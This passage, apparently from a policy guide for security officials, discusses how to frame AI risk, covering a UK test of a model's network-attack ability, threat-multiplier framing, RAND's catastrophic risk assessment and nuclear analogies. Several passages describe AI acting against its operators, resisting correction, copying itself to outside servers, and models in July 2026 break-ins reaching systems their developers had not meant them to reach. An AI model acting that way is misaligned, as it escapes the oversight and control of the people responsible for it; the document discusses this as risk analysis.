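The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this framing in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject treating AI as a "separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, though they do not claim that it is trivial. On this view, people and institutions cause the harm, and they take decades to reorganise around a new technology, which leaves time to adapt. The warnings it treats as overstated are mainly those about autonomous, uncontrollable AI.

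The policy is to strengthen ordinary defences and the institutions that run them. AISI gave much the same advice after its test, telling organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs. Useful evidence includes how fast organisations adopt AI, what goes wrong in real use, and how models perform against defended networks.

The record of older technologies is a reasonable place to start, but criminals have no procurement rules to follow and may adopt AI faster than hospitals and ministries do. The normal-technology framing is also no reason to ignore surprising results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an analysis from a research institute that tracks AI progress, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability since early 2025. The model was a real advance, but reaching a point on an existing trend early is still compatible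 with AI being a normal technology.

### The same finding in six briefings

A briefer could turn AISI's result into any of these lines:

| Framing | Briefing line | What it adds to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Race | "AI can now take over a company's network, and if we slow down China will have the better version." | China is close behind, and American restraint would let it lead. |
| Misuse | "Criminals will soon be able to break into our weaker networks without skilled hackers." | Criminals can get such a model and find a way into the network first. |
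| Loss of control | "An AI that can take over a network when told to could also do it when told not to." | The model might disobey. AISI told it to attack. |
| Unreliable military systems | "This tool fails four times in ten, so no commander should depend on it." | Armed forces would use it this way, and its failure rate in a simulation would hold in the field. |
| Strategic stability | "In a crisis, a government may strike early because it fears that AI will disable its command networks." | Military networks are vulnerable too, and leaders would act on that fear. |
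| Normal technology | "The model beat a small network that nobody was defending, so we should get on with patching ours." | Ordinary defences would stop it, and organisations will install them in time. |

The last line sounds the most cautious, but it also goes beyond the evidence, because AISI did not test a defended network. The fourth presents six successes in ten as a failing, while the others present the same result as a danger. A careful briefer would state the result as AISI reported it and put any further claim in a separate sentence, with its own evidence, so that an official who rejects the claim still has the finding.

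### "Catastrophic" or "existential"

Speakers also have to decide how large a disaster to warn of. In *Catalyzing Crisis*, Drexel and Withers chose "catastrophic" for national security readers and tried to distinguish it from "existential". They rank crises by how well a state can respond. Emergencies need a local response and disasters a regional one. A catastrophe needs the highest level of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

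Drexel and Withers give good reasons for focusing on catastrophe rather than existential risk. Experts disagree sharply about existential risk, while the abilities that could enable a catastrophe are closer to development. Many AI catastrophes would also be versions of dangers that Washington already prioritises, such as biological attack, nuclear escalation and financial collapse. The definition also gives officials a role, since states respond to catastrophes. The survey of security practitioners suggests that Drexel and Withers judged this audience correctly, since a sizeable minority took the chance of an AI catastrophe seriously but most thought extinction very unlikely.

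CNAS (2024) called catastrophic risks more likely than existential ones when it announced the primer. If existential events are a subset of catastrophes, as in Chin's definition, catastrophes must be at least as likely as existential events. But Drexel and Withers treat the two as separate bands on a scale, so under their definition the claim needs evidence.

The term "catastrophic" has drawbacks. It focuses attention on response, but prevention is the only option for an event that no state could survive. Planners who never discuss extinction may also undervalue a precaution that matters mostly in the worst case. And the definition fits a sudden shock better than a slow transfer of decisions to machines, which might never lead a government to declare an emergency. A briefer can keep "catastrophic" as the main term and still say in one sentence that some researchers fear a worse outcome, and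 how likely they think it is.

It isn't clear that stronger words put people off in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that asked about the same sentence, which calls for making the "risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Neither group saw a version that said "catastrophe", so the surveys cannot show how the word "extinction" affected the answers, and agreeing with a sentence in a poll is different from trusting a briefer who says it.

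Two other claims in Drexel and Withers's 2024 primer need care. The first is that AI systems at the time did not yet significantly alter existing catastrophic risks in any one domain. AISI notes that two years before its Mythos test, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, so that judgement needs rechecking before anyone repeats it. The second is that AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China, because of its push to speed up AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of accidents. These are reasons to worry about China, but comparing it with the United States would require the same scrutiny of American companies.

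### Checking one's own choice

A briefer who chooses the same framing every time may be describing their own view of AI more than the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' booklet on global risk offers a useful check for this by sorting opinion about AI into hype, superintelligence and normal technology. People who think AI is mostly hype expect its present limitations to last and its costs to hold it back, so they readily accept that military AI is unreliable. Those who expect superintelligence foresee sudden jumps in ability and tend to focus on loss of control or a race for the decisive system. Those who see AI as a normal technology look for a person or organisation behind the harm, and tend to find misuse or careless deployment.

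The booklet's five questions for anyone who proposes a policy can expose this:

- Who is the relevant actor: people, people working with AI, or the AI itself?
- What evidence are you relying on?
- Are you mainly worried about accident, misuse or loss of control?
- What evidence would change your mind?
- Will it arrive before the chance to act has passed?

Suppose a briefer uses the AISI result to warn of misuse. The actors are criminals with an AI tool, and the evidence is a simulation, with no record of real attacks to support it. The briefer should change their mind if models repeatedly fail against defended networks, and AISI plans tests with active monitoring and real-time incident response. The last question is the hardest. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI does not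 offer this as a forecast, but at that pace the length would grow more than thirtyfold in two years. Generous and colleagues say that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. An official who waits for better evidence may get it before the threat arrives but still have too little time to change the equipment.

### What experiments have found

The best experiment on how officials respond to AI framings comes from US state politics. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office randomly received a story, expert information, or basic background on the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams,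 whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Offices responded equally to the competition and ethics framings. Schiff and Schiff (2024) say in a later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that this was true regardless of political party. So the emails did not need to mention China to interest these legislators in AI.

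The study measured attention, through clicks on links and webinar sign-ups, not whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. It did not test a warning of catastrophe, and it took place a year before ChatGPT was released. State legislators also do different work from intelligence analysts, whose job includes reading material that does not interest them.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment with voters in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, people judge invented options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The scenarios covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, with different risks and benefits. In general, participants preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international cooperation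 to national control. The experiment measured policy preferences, so it doesn't show which description of the danger would change a voter's mind.

There appears to be no published randomised test of the six framings on defence or intelligence officials, so claims about which one works with them rest on experience and anecdote. Such a test would not be hard to run. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings, including a baseline news article that avoided existential risk. A defence college could do the same with two versions of a briefing on the AISI result, then ask each group how likely they thought the harm was and what they would spend money on.

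## Saying whether AI multiplies existing threats or creates a new one

A threat multiplier is a factor that makes existing dangers more likely or worse. Security officials often describe AI this way because it lets them discuss hackers, pathogens and nuclear crises without first agreeing on what AI is or might become. Jay Clayton, who was Director of National Intelligence by October 2026, told CNBC that cyber risks were not new but that AI "amplifies" them, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*. His answer matched what the government was already trying to do, which was to harden American networks and stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

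The term "threat multiplier" fits a good deal of what AI does. But it doesn't cover dangers that did not exist before AI, so a briefer who uses it has to decide whether there are any such dangers and how large they are.

### From climate change to AI

The phrase "threat multiplier" comes from climate policy. In 2006 Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official, was working for CNA, a non-profit that advises the US military. She asked about a dozen retired admirals and generals to study what global warming would mean for national security. Many of them doubted the science, according to BuzzFeed News' *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate*, and they spent a year questioning scientists, soldiers, spies and sceptics. Early in 2007, when the report was almost ready, Goodman wanted a term that would appeal to defence officials and also reach a wider public,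 as she later told the Wilson Center. She adapted "force multiplier", which officers used for anything from laser-guided bombs to satellite navigation.

CNA published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* that April and called climate change "a threat multiplier for instability" in some of the world's most volatile regions. Drought and flooding reduce food and water supplies, and people move in search of both. Already weak governments cannot cope, extremists take advantage, and the United States sends troops to help restore order. Armed forces had dealt with all of these problems before. The study covered the next 30 to 40 years, about as long as it takes to develop new military capabilities.

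"Force multiplier" once referred to an actual number. The Navalist explains that analysts who compared armies by counting their weapons found that some armies consistently fought better or worse than the count suggested. The analysts therefore multiplied the count by a figure that represented training, morale and anything else missing from the data. People who call something a threat multiplier seldom give a figure.

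The new phrase spread quickly. Two senators, John Warner and Hillary Clinton, got the Senate Armed Services Committee to ask the Defense Department for an assessment of climate risks. By 2014 the defence secretary was using the term and the Pentagon was adding extreme weather to its war games. That year the retired officers met again and called climate change a "catalyst for instability and conflict" (IISD, 2014), which gives it a more active role than "threat multiplier" does. Goodman and Baudu (2023), in *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"*, trace the term's adoption in the United States and abroad and acknowledge that the term is debated. BuzzFeed News observed that American climate politics still grew intensely partisan in the same years, until a compromise on carbon emissions was out of reach.

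People who write about AI use several terms for the idea that it multiplies existing threats. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* describes AI as amplifying nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett, who began her career in nuclear non-proliferation, writes that AI has "supercharged" the threat of nuclear weapons. By the end of the Federation's project on global risk, she thought of AI as a "force multiplier", the phrase Goodman had adapted. She also writes that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk", which leaves open that it may do that as well.

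### Why planners like the term

Responding to a new threat requires an office, a budget line and often a law, and may take money from existing offices, while a multiplied threat only requires expanding an existing plan. If AI makes biological attacks likelier, the officials who buy vaccines and run disease surveillance can ask for more of both. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) gives an example from Britain, where the 2025 Strategic Defence Review prioritised chemical and biological defence, which armed forces have worked on for a century.

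The term also lets a speaker avoid an argument about causes. The retired officers wrote in their 2007 report for CNA that they were "moving beyond the arguments of cause and effect", and then discussed what climate change would mean for organising, training and equipping the armed services. An officer who doubted that people were warming the planet could still worry about a naval base a few feet above sea level. Similarly, an official can worry about AI-assisted hacking while thinking superintelligence is a fantasy.

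Leaving the cause out of the framing can mean that nobody addresses it. On climate change, the Pentagon could prepare for floods and leave emissions to someone else. The equivalent for AI would be to patch networks and stockpile vaccines while ignoring how companies train, test and release their models. That might be the right division of labour for a defence ministry, but someone else in government then has to oversee what the companies do.

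Dividing AI among the agencies responsible for older threats makes that harder. The same model could help a criminal hack a hospital, a scientist design an experiment and a military analyst pick a target. The cyber agency, the health department and the defence ministry would each record their part of the risk, but none would be responsible for the model. The Future of Life Institute similarly complains that policy thinkers have mostly studied dangerous technologies one at a time.

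### Risk factors and military AI

The term "existential risk factor", from research on catastrophic risk, sounds much like "threat multiplier" but means something different. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it in *The Precipice* (2020) for anything that raises the total chance of an existential catastrophe, even if it could not cause one by itself. His main example is war between great powers, which might leave most of humanity alive but could also drive governments to build worse weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers. Ord judges the size of a factor by comparing the total risk with and without it.

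A planner applies a threat multiplier to one named danger, whereas Ord's measure covers every route to the worst outcome. If AI-made fakes led governments to distrust everything they heard from each other, pandemics, wars and accidents would all become somewhat harder to manage. A planner would have trouble entering that effect under any single threat, but Ord's measure would include it. Conversely, if AI helped terrorists kill ten million people, it would be a serious threat multiplier, but it might barely change the risk of extinction if civilisation then recovered.

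*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies Ord's idea to AI that exists now or will soon. It appeared two months before ChatGPT, when most writing on AI and extinction was about hypothetical future systems.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, consider only military AI. They ask whether it could be a global catastrophic risk in its own right and whether it could contribute to an existing one. A swarm of autonomous weapons that killed on a vast scale would be a risk in its own right, whereas software that gave a false warning of a missile attack would contribute to the existing risk of nuclear war. They call for particular attention to how AI interacts with weapons as destructive as nuclear ones. Because they examine both possibilities, their chapter does not support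 the claim that AI is "only" a contributor, despite its title.

### RAND's 2024 assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the US homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA to coordinate the 30-year assessment of catastrophic and existential risk. They must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal operational plans for emergencies, and test it in a national exercise. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate asked a research centre that RAND runs for the department to work on the assessment.

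*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the unclassified research on six hazards. It gives AI its own chapter, although the Act does not name AI. Its conclusions do not necessarily reflect the department's views, so a briefer should credit them to RAND, not the US government.

| Hazard | Most serious consequences | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
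| AI | Worsens nuclear, pandemic and climate risks; may destabilise societies or disempower people | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, possibly extinction | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Apparently rising |
| Severe pandemics | Mass illness and death | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Apparently rising |
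| Severe climate change | Death, disruption and damaged ecosystems | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Apparently rising |
| Asteroids and comets | Widespread destruction, possibly extinction | Geological record and telescope observations | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | Damage to the environment and ecosystems | Clear that eruptions happen, unclear on global effects | Steady or falling |

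The best-known conclusion is the first in the table, that AI amplifies risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Willis and colleagues wrote that one can think of AI as "adding entropy and chaos to already-wicked problems", a line that the journalist Ken Klippenstein quotes in his newsletter (Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*). They added that this chaos does not require superintelligent AI, since existing and near-future systems could produce it.

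The image of AI as entropy is easy to remember, and it helps with officials who think talk of superintelligence is silly. But entropy suggests disorder that only ever grows, which describes AI poorly because AI also finds software flaws for the people who repair them. The image also suggests that nobody in particular is responsible.

The RAND assessment covers more than AI's amplification of existing threats. It lists "human disempowerment" among the possible consequences, meaning that people lose their say over their own future. An increase in pandemic or nuclear risk, however large, would not amount to this. One of the assessment's charts also has separate entries for AI's effects on existing risks and for "unaligned" artificial general intelligence, whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Citing RAND as having found that AI only amplifies existing dangers omits this part of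 the assessment.

Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and judged the evidence inadequate to predict one within the period they studied. They therefore argued that governments should write plans for a catastrophic risk once the evidence about it is adequate, and fund research to reduce the uncertainty in the meantime. Their list of ways to reduce AI risk includes testing, human oversight of important decisions, the ability to withdraw a system that goes wrong, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. But they entered "not applicable" under response and recovery, because nobody knew what form an AI disaster would take.

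The "Not applicable" entry fits badly with the claim that AI amplifies existing risks. If AI causes harm through a pandemic, then developing medical countermeasures faster, which is listed under pandemics, is also a response to AI. The entry makes sense only for dangers that did not exist before AI.

The people who worked on the assessment had different worries. At a RAND event early in 2024, Nidhi Kalra, who worked on the AI chapter, said she was less worried about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and inequality. Benjamin Boudreaux feared that harms would accumulate slowly, as they do with climate change, and weaken institutions. Edward Geist, who worked on nuclear war, called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity", because machines could make the same mistakes as people, but faster and in larger numbers. Geist's version is useful for a briefing because it covers mistakes,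 while most descriptions of AI as a threat multiplier focus on malicious use.

### What has changed since 2024

Willis and colleagues described the state of knowledge in 2024, and a briefer who repeats "little empirical evidence exists" should give the date. There is now more evidence about amplification, especially in cyber operations. The UK's test of Claude Mythos Preview measured what a model could do to an undefended network. In June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). The warning was a forecast rather than a finding, but intelligence agencies rarely commit to a date that close.

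According to Frudd, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the Iranian regime had used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East. This is a clear example of AI as a threat multiplier, because a long-standing adversary was using better tools to do something it had always wanted to do. The finding that Iran used the models does not show how much they helped.

Evidence about AI as a new threat has also grown. No hostile government or criminal was behind the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in July 2026. None of this amounts to a catastrophe, so the likelihood of one remains about as uncertain as Willis and colleagues found it.

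### Putting numbers on it

The multiplier and the new threat fit into one sum:

Total yearly risk = sum of (baseline risk × multiplier) + risk that exists only because of AI

The baseline is the yearly chance of a given catastrophe if there were no AI. The multiplier is how many times more likely AI makes that catastrophe. The last term covers catastrophes that could not happen without AI.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without AI, the yearly chance of nuclear war would be 0.5% and the chance of an engineered pandemic 0.1%. AI multiplies the first by 1.2, to 0.6%, and the second by 2, to 0.2%. It also adds a 0.05% chance of a catastrophe of its own. The total yearly chance rises from 0.60% to 0.85%. If the yearly figures stay constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years rises from about 5.8% to about 8.2%.

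In this example, AI doubles the pandemic risk and raises the nuclear risk by only a fifth, yet each increase is 0.1 percentage points. The increase depends as much on the baseline as on the multiplier, so a briefer who reports only that AI "doubles" one risk and "slightly raises" the other would direct attention to the pandemic for no good reason.

The baselines can also mislead because they may already include the effect of AI. An expert who today puts the yearly chance of nuclear war at 0.5% has probably allowed for AI in warning systems and cyber attacks. A briefer who then multiplies that figure by 1.2 to account for AI counts its effect twice. Briefers can avoid this by asking the source of each baseline whether it already includes AI.

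The sum also leaves out how bad each catastrophe would be. An event that killed 20 million people would count the same as one that killed two billion. If AI made attacks deadlier, the multiplier would rise, but only because more attacks would pass whatever threshold defines a catastrophe.

### When multipliers interact or fall below one

Willis and colleagues list interactions among hazards as one of four drivers of global risk. Some interactions add less risk than they seem to. If an engineered pandemic frightened and weakened governments so much that nuclear war became ten times as likely for a year, this would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the yearly total, because the pandemic itself has only a 0.2% chance of happening in the example above.

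Interactions matter more when one of the events is common. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, an analysis by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that even the worst cyber attack would not approach extinction, but that an attack could give someone access to nuclear or biological weapons. Cyber attacks happen every day. The invented example has no line for them because they fall short of catastrophe on their own, but they could raise both of the lines it does have.

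Suppose AI shortens the time leaders have to decide, which multiplies nuclear risk by 1.2, and helps intruders corrupt the data in warning systems, which multiplies it by 1.5. If the two effects are independent, together they multiply the risk by 1.8. But a crew with less time is also less likely to notice corrupted data, so the combined effect could be larger. If the two effects together tripled the risk, nuclear risk would be 1.5% a year and total risk 1.75%. Two specialists who each studied one effect would each have reported a modest increase, and nobody would have been asked to study the combination.

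A multiplier can also be less than 1. AI can find software flaws for defenders to repair, and it might spot outbreaks sooner or help a commander recognise a false alarm. If these benefits outweighed the harms, and AI multiplied nuclear risk by 0.9 and pandemic risk by 0.8, the total risk would be 0.58%. That is slightly lower than with no AI, even with the AI-only risk included.

| Invented case | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | AI-only | Total per year | Over ten years |
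|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0 | 0.60% | 5.8% |
| AI raises both risks | 0.60% | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.85% | 8.2% |
| Two nuclear effects reinforce each other | 1.50% | 0.20% | 0.05% | 1.75% | 16.2% |
| AI helps defence more than attack | 0.45% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.58% | 5.7% |

The last row is close to the hope behind much government policy on AI. That hope would fail if the AI-only risk were 0.08% instead of 0.05%, because the benefits to defence come to only 0.07 points. It also depends on defenders adopting AI as fast as attackers do. A multiplier might easily be above 1 for several years while hospitals and ministries catch up, then fall below 1. Saying that AI helps both sides is therefore incomplete without saying which side gets the help first.

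### Measuring a multiplier

Measuring how much AI multiplies a threat requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who do not. Many striking demonstrations lack this comparison. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a briefing for officials at the White House complex. They held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. RAND describes the prop as a powerful message about how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to such weapons. The demonstration showed what a chatbot would tell an expert, but not how much the expert had needed the chatbot or whether an amateur could have used the answer.

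Hong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core series of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

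Dividing the first figure by the second gives a multiplier of about 0.8, which would mean AI made success slightly less likely. But only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so by a rough calculation the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8. That range includes both no effect and the doubling of pandemic risk invented for the earlier example. To detect a doubling reliably, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

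Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on each of the five tasks. The AI group did better on four, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI in mid-2025 could not turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker, but weak evidence on whether it gave some smaller help.

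At the 2024 event, Jeff Alstott of RAND made the common argument that a lack of information and knowledge had historically held back people who wanted biological weapons, and that AI could close the gap. But most of the novices failed even with a very knowledgeable assistant, which suggests that a lack of practical skill also held them back.

The trial's results may not apply to later models, which are considerably more capable than those of mid-2025. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The trial also tested novices, and AI may help a trained biologist more, or in other ways. The multiplier on pandemic risk depends not only on success in the laboratory but also on how many people attempt an attack, which a trial with volunteers can't measure. If AI led twice as many people to attempt an attack without changing their chance of success, the risk would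 double.

### Does AI only magnify old threats?

Klippenstein makes the strongest recent case for treating AI only as a multiplier of existing threats. In September 2026 he argued that the people who dominate the public debate have a stake in its outcome. AI companies profit from the attention that warnings of extinction bring, and would benefit from licensing rules that smaller competitors could not afford. Those who mock the warnings, such as the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, favour openly available models, which the same rules would hurt. He therefore turned to the intelligence agencies. In his view they are prone to inflating threats, so their restraint about AI carries weight. As he reads them, "AI simply magnifies threats that are already there."

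His best evidence is a list of five AI problems from the Department of Homeland Security's threat assessment: disinformation, cyber operations and financial crime, extremist recruitment, the spread of chemical and biological knowledge, and attacks on AI's own safety controls and training data. He points out that almost all of these are older than AI. AI lets people produce more propaganda, and faster, but it is still propaganda. Extremists used social media for years without AI. He argues that these problems are not the end of the world, not that they are unimportant.

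Much of Klippenstein's argument is fair, and his point about motives is a useful corrective for officials who hear mainly from companies. But a company can profit from a true warning. His official sources also support his conclusion less than he suggests. He quotes three lines on AI from the agencies' 2026 assessment. In one, the agencies call it essential that humans "maintain control of the machines", and another is the warning about AI's autonomy. Neither describes an older threat that AI has magnified, though Klippenstein could reply that both are ordinary advice about equipment. The Homeland Security list dates from September 2024. He takes the entropy line from RAND's assessment of the same year but doesn't mention that the assessment also lists human disempowerment.

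Someone could agree that AI creates no new threats and still think it the most urgent problem in national security, because the threats it "simply magnifies" include nuclear war, which Willis and colleagues thought could kill billions of people. In the invented case where two nuclear effects reinforce each other, the total risk nearly triples, and almost all of the increase comes from the nuclear danger that has existed since the 1940s.

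The more basic objection is that the multiplier account leaves out loss of control. Before AI, the yearly chance that a machine would act against its operators, resist correction and cause a catastrophe was effectively zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so an account that treats AI only as a multiplier puts this risk at zero, however capable the systems become.

A defender of the multiplier can answer that an AI out of control would still need some way to do harm, and that the likely ways are old ones, such as pathogens, cyber attacks and nuclear weapons. A pandemic caused by an AI could be counted under "pandemics" with a larger multiplier, and the total would be the same. This approach also works for some policies, since a vaccine protects people whoever released the pathogen, but it works less well for prevention. Police and intelligence agencies look for people with a motive, and they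 would need quite different methods to detect that an AI system had copied itself to outside servers and to cut off its access. A gradual loss of human control over important decisions, without mass death, would not fit under any older threat.

The sum needs another term for loss of control, though that term could be very small. With the invented figure of 0.05%, AI-only risk accounts for a fifth of the increase. At 0.5%, the total would be 1.3%, and AI-only risk would account for most of the increase. Klippenstein in effect sets this term to zero. The July break-ins make zero harder to defend, because the models reached real systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. But the break-ins did nothing close to catastrophic damage, and they give no basis for choosing between 0.05% and 0.5%.

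A briefer can accept nearly everything on the Homeland Security list and still keep a separate line for AI-only risk, marked "unknown" if necessary. An official who sees that entry can ask who is working on the estimate. If the line is missing, the official will probably assume that someone looked and found nothing.

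## Testing an analogy before using it

An official who sees a risk marked "unknown" will probably ask what it resembles. Speakers most often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and sometimes to the Manhattan Project, pandemics or the Year 2000 computer problem. Each comparison implies a policy. Nuclear weapons suggest treaties and inspectors, for example, while the Manhattan Project suggests a crash programme to finish first. A listener who accepts the comparison may also accept the policy without hearing an argument for it.

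### A four-step test

*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, describes the comparisons that President Johnson's advisers used in 1965 as the United States went to war in Vietnam. Many of them thought of Korea, where American troops had saved the South but drawn China into the war. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had beaten the French in 1954, and he argued against sending troops. In Khong's account, the Korean analogy influenced how the United States fought as well as the decision to fight, and Johnson escalated gradually partly because a heavier attack on North Vietnam might have brought China in again. Khong found that policymakers tend to choose cases that look similar on the surface and keep using them even as contrary evidence builds up.

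In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, suggest writing down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what is only presumed. The next step is to list how the old case resembles the present one and how it differs.

Such a list can grow very long, and most of the entries won't matter. Uranium is radioactive and computer chips are not, which makes no difference to who would win a race but a great deal to an inspector looking for hidden stock. It therefore helps to start from the conclusion:

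1. State the conclusion that the analogy is meant to support.
2. List the features of the old case that produced that outcome.
3. Check whether AI has each of them.
4. Look for a rival analogy that supports the opposite conclusion, and test it the same way.

### Nuclear weapons

An analogy with nuclear weapons might lead to the conclusion that international inspectors could stop the most dangerous AI from spreading. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped limit the spread, but so did some features of nuclear technology.

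A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. The IAEA's working figure for a first bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. The most capable AI needs advanced chips, which are also scarce and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect, and there is no fixed number at which they become dangerous. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors.

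Nuclear programmes are also fairly visible. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, and seismometers around the world can detect a test explosion. Satellites can find the biggest data centres by their size and heat, but satellite images cannot show whether the machines inside are training a dangerous model or running a shopping website.

Early nuclear programmes and frontier AI differ more sharply in the number of actors and who owns them. Only a few governments had nuclear programmes in the early years, and in 1946 Congress made fissile material in the United States the property of the government. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, and several more in allied European countries. Most of them are private companies. A treaty binds states, so a government that signed one would first need the legal power to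 control its own firms.

Civilian and military uses are easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons use about 90%, so a country can generate electricity without making bomb-grade uranium. AI has no such gap, because the same model can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders.

The last difference is how quickly each technology can be copied. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, because it had to build the production plants first. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it.

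The nuclear analogy supports controlling chips before a model exists much better than it supports controlling the model afterwards. It also depends on a political condition that may not hold for AI. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both had an interest in keeping other countries from getting them.

Encryption is a good rival analogy. For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Programmers published it anyway, copies spread over the internet, and by 2000 the government had given up most of the controls. This suggests governments cannot contain useful software. But encryption ran on any home computer, whereas training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Uranium is therefore the better comparison for a model still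 in training, and encryption for one that anybody can download. A briefer can use both analogies if they say which stage each one applies to.

### What researchers have drawn from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover early attempts to control the technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The "nuclear analogy" is therefore several analogies, and a speaker who uses it should say whether they mean nuclear weapons, the arms race, the treaties or nuclear power.

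Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying in the early nuclear years that secrecy would not gain much time, so he thinks it unwise to put off AI safety research until just before someone builds a powerful system. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND study the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. They think the Soviet Union rejected the plan out of suspicion that it would preserve American dominance, and they expect rivals to react the same way to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

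The idea of an "IAEA for AI" comes up often, and most who examine it stress its limits. They point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, and the lack of a shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker, in a more hopeful study of arms control, argues that verifying an AI treaty might be manageable if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods early. Researchers also tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because most AI is not a weapon, though they accept it for military AI.

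Hatz found the work on domestic safety, which mostly covers regulated industries such as nuclear power and aviation, to be the most optimistic. In nuclear power, an operator must show that certain risks stay below set limits before going ahead. Regulators could ask the same of AI developers without a treaty or China's agreement. This comparison is much less dramatic than one with the bomb, but it is more useful to officials who write safety rules.

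Hatz argues that critics of the nuclear analogy attach too much importance to the differences. She says that even without a close likeness, the analogy can provide a vocabulary for strategy, help identify what won't work and make bold proposals respectable. She is right about vocabulary, since it is hard to explain why deterrence might fail for AI without the concepts of deterrence. But a warning does depend on some likeness. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if China would see an American proposal today as the Soviet Union saw that one. As for bold proposals, statesmen seriously discussed giving up a nuclear monopoly, which shows that such ideas can be considered, but not that they would succeed.

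### Deterrence by sabotage

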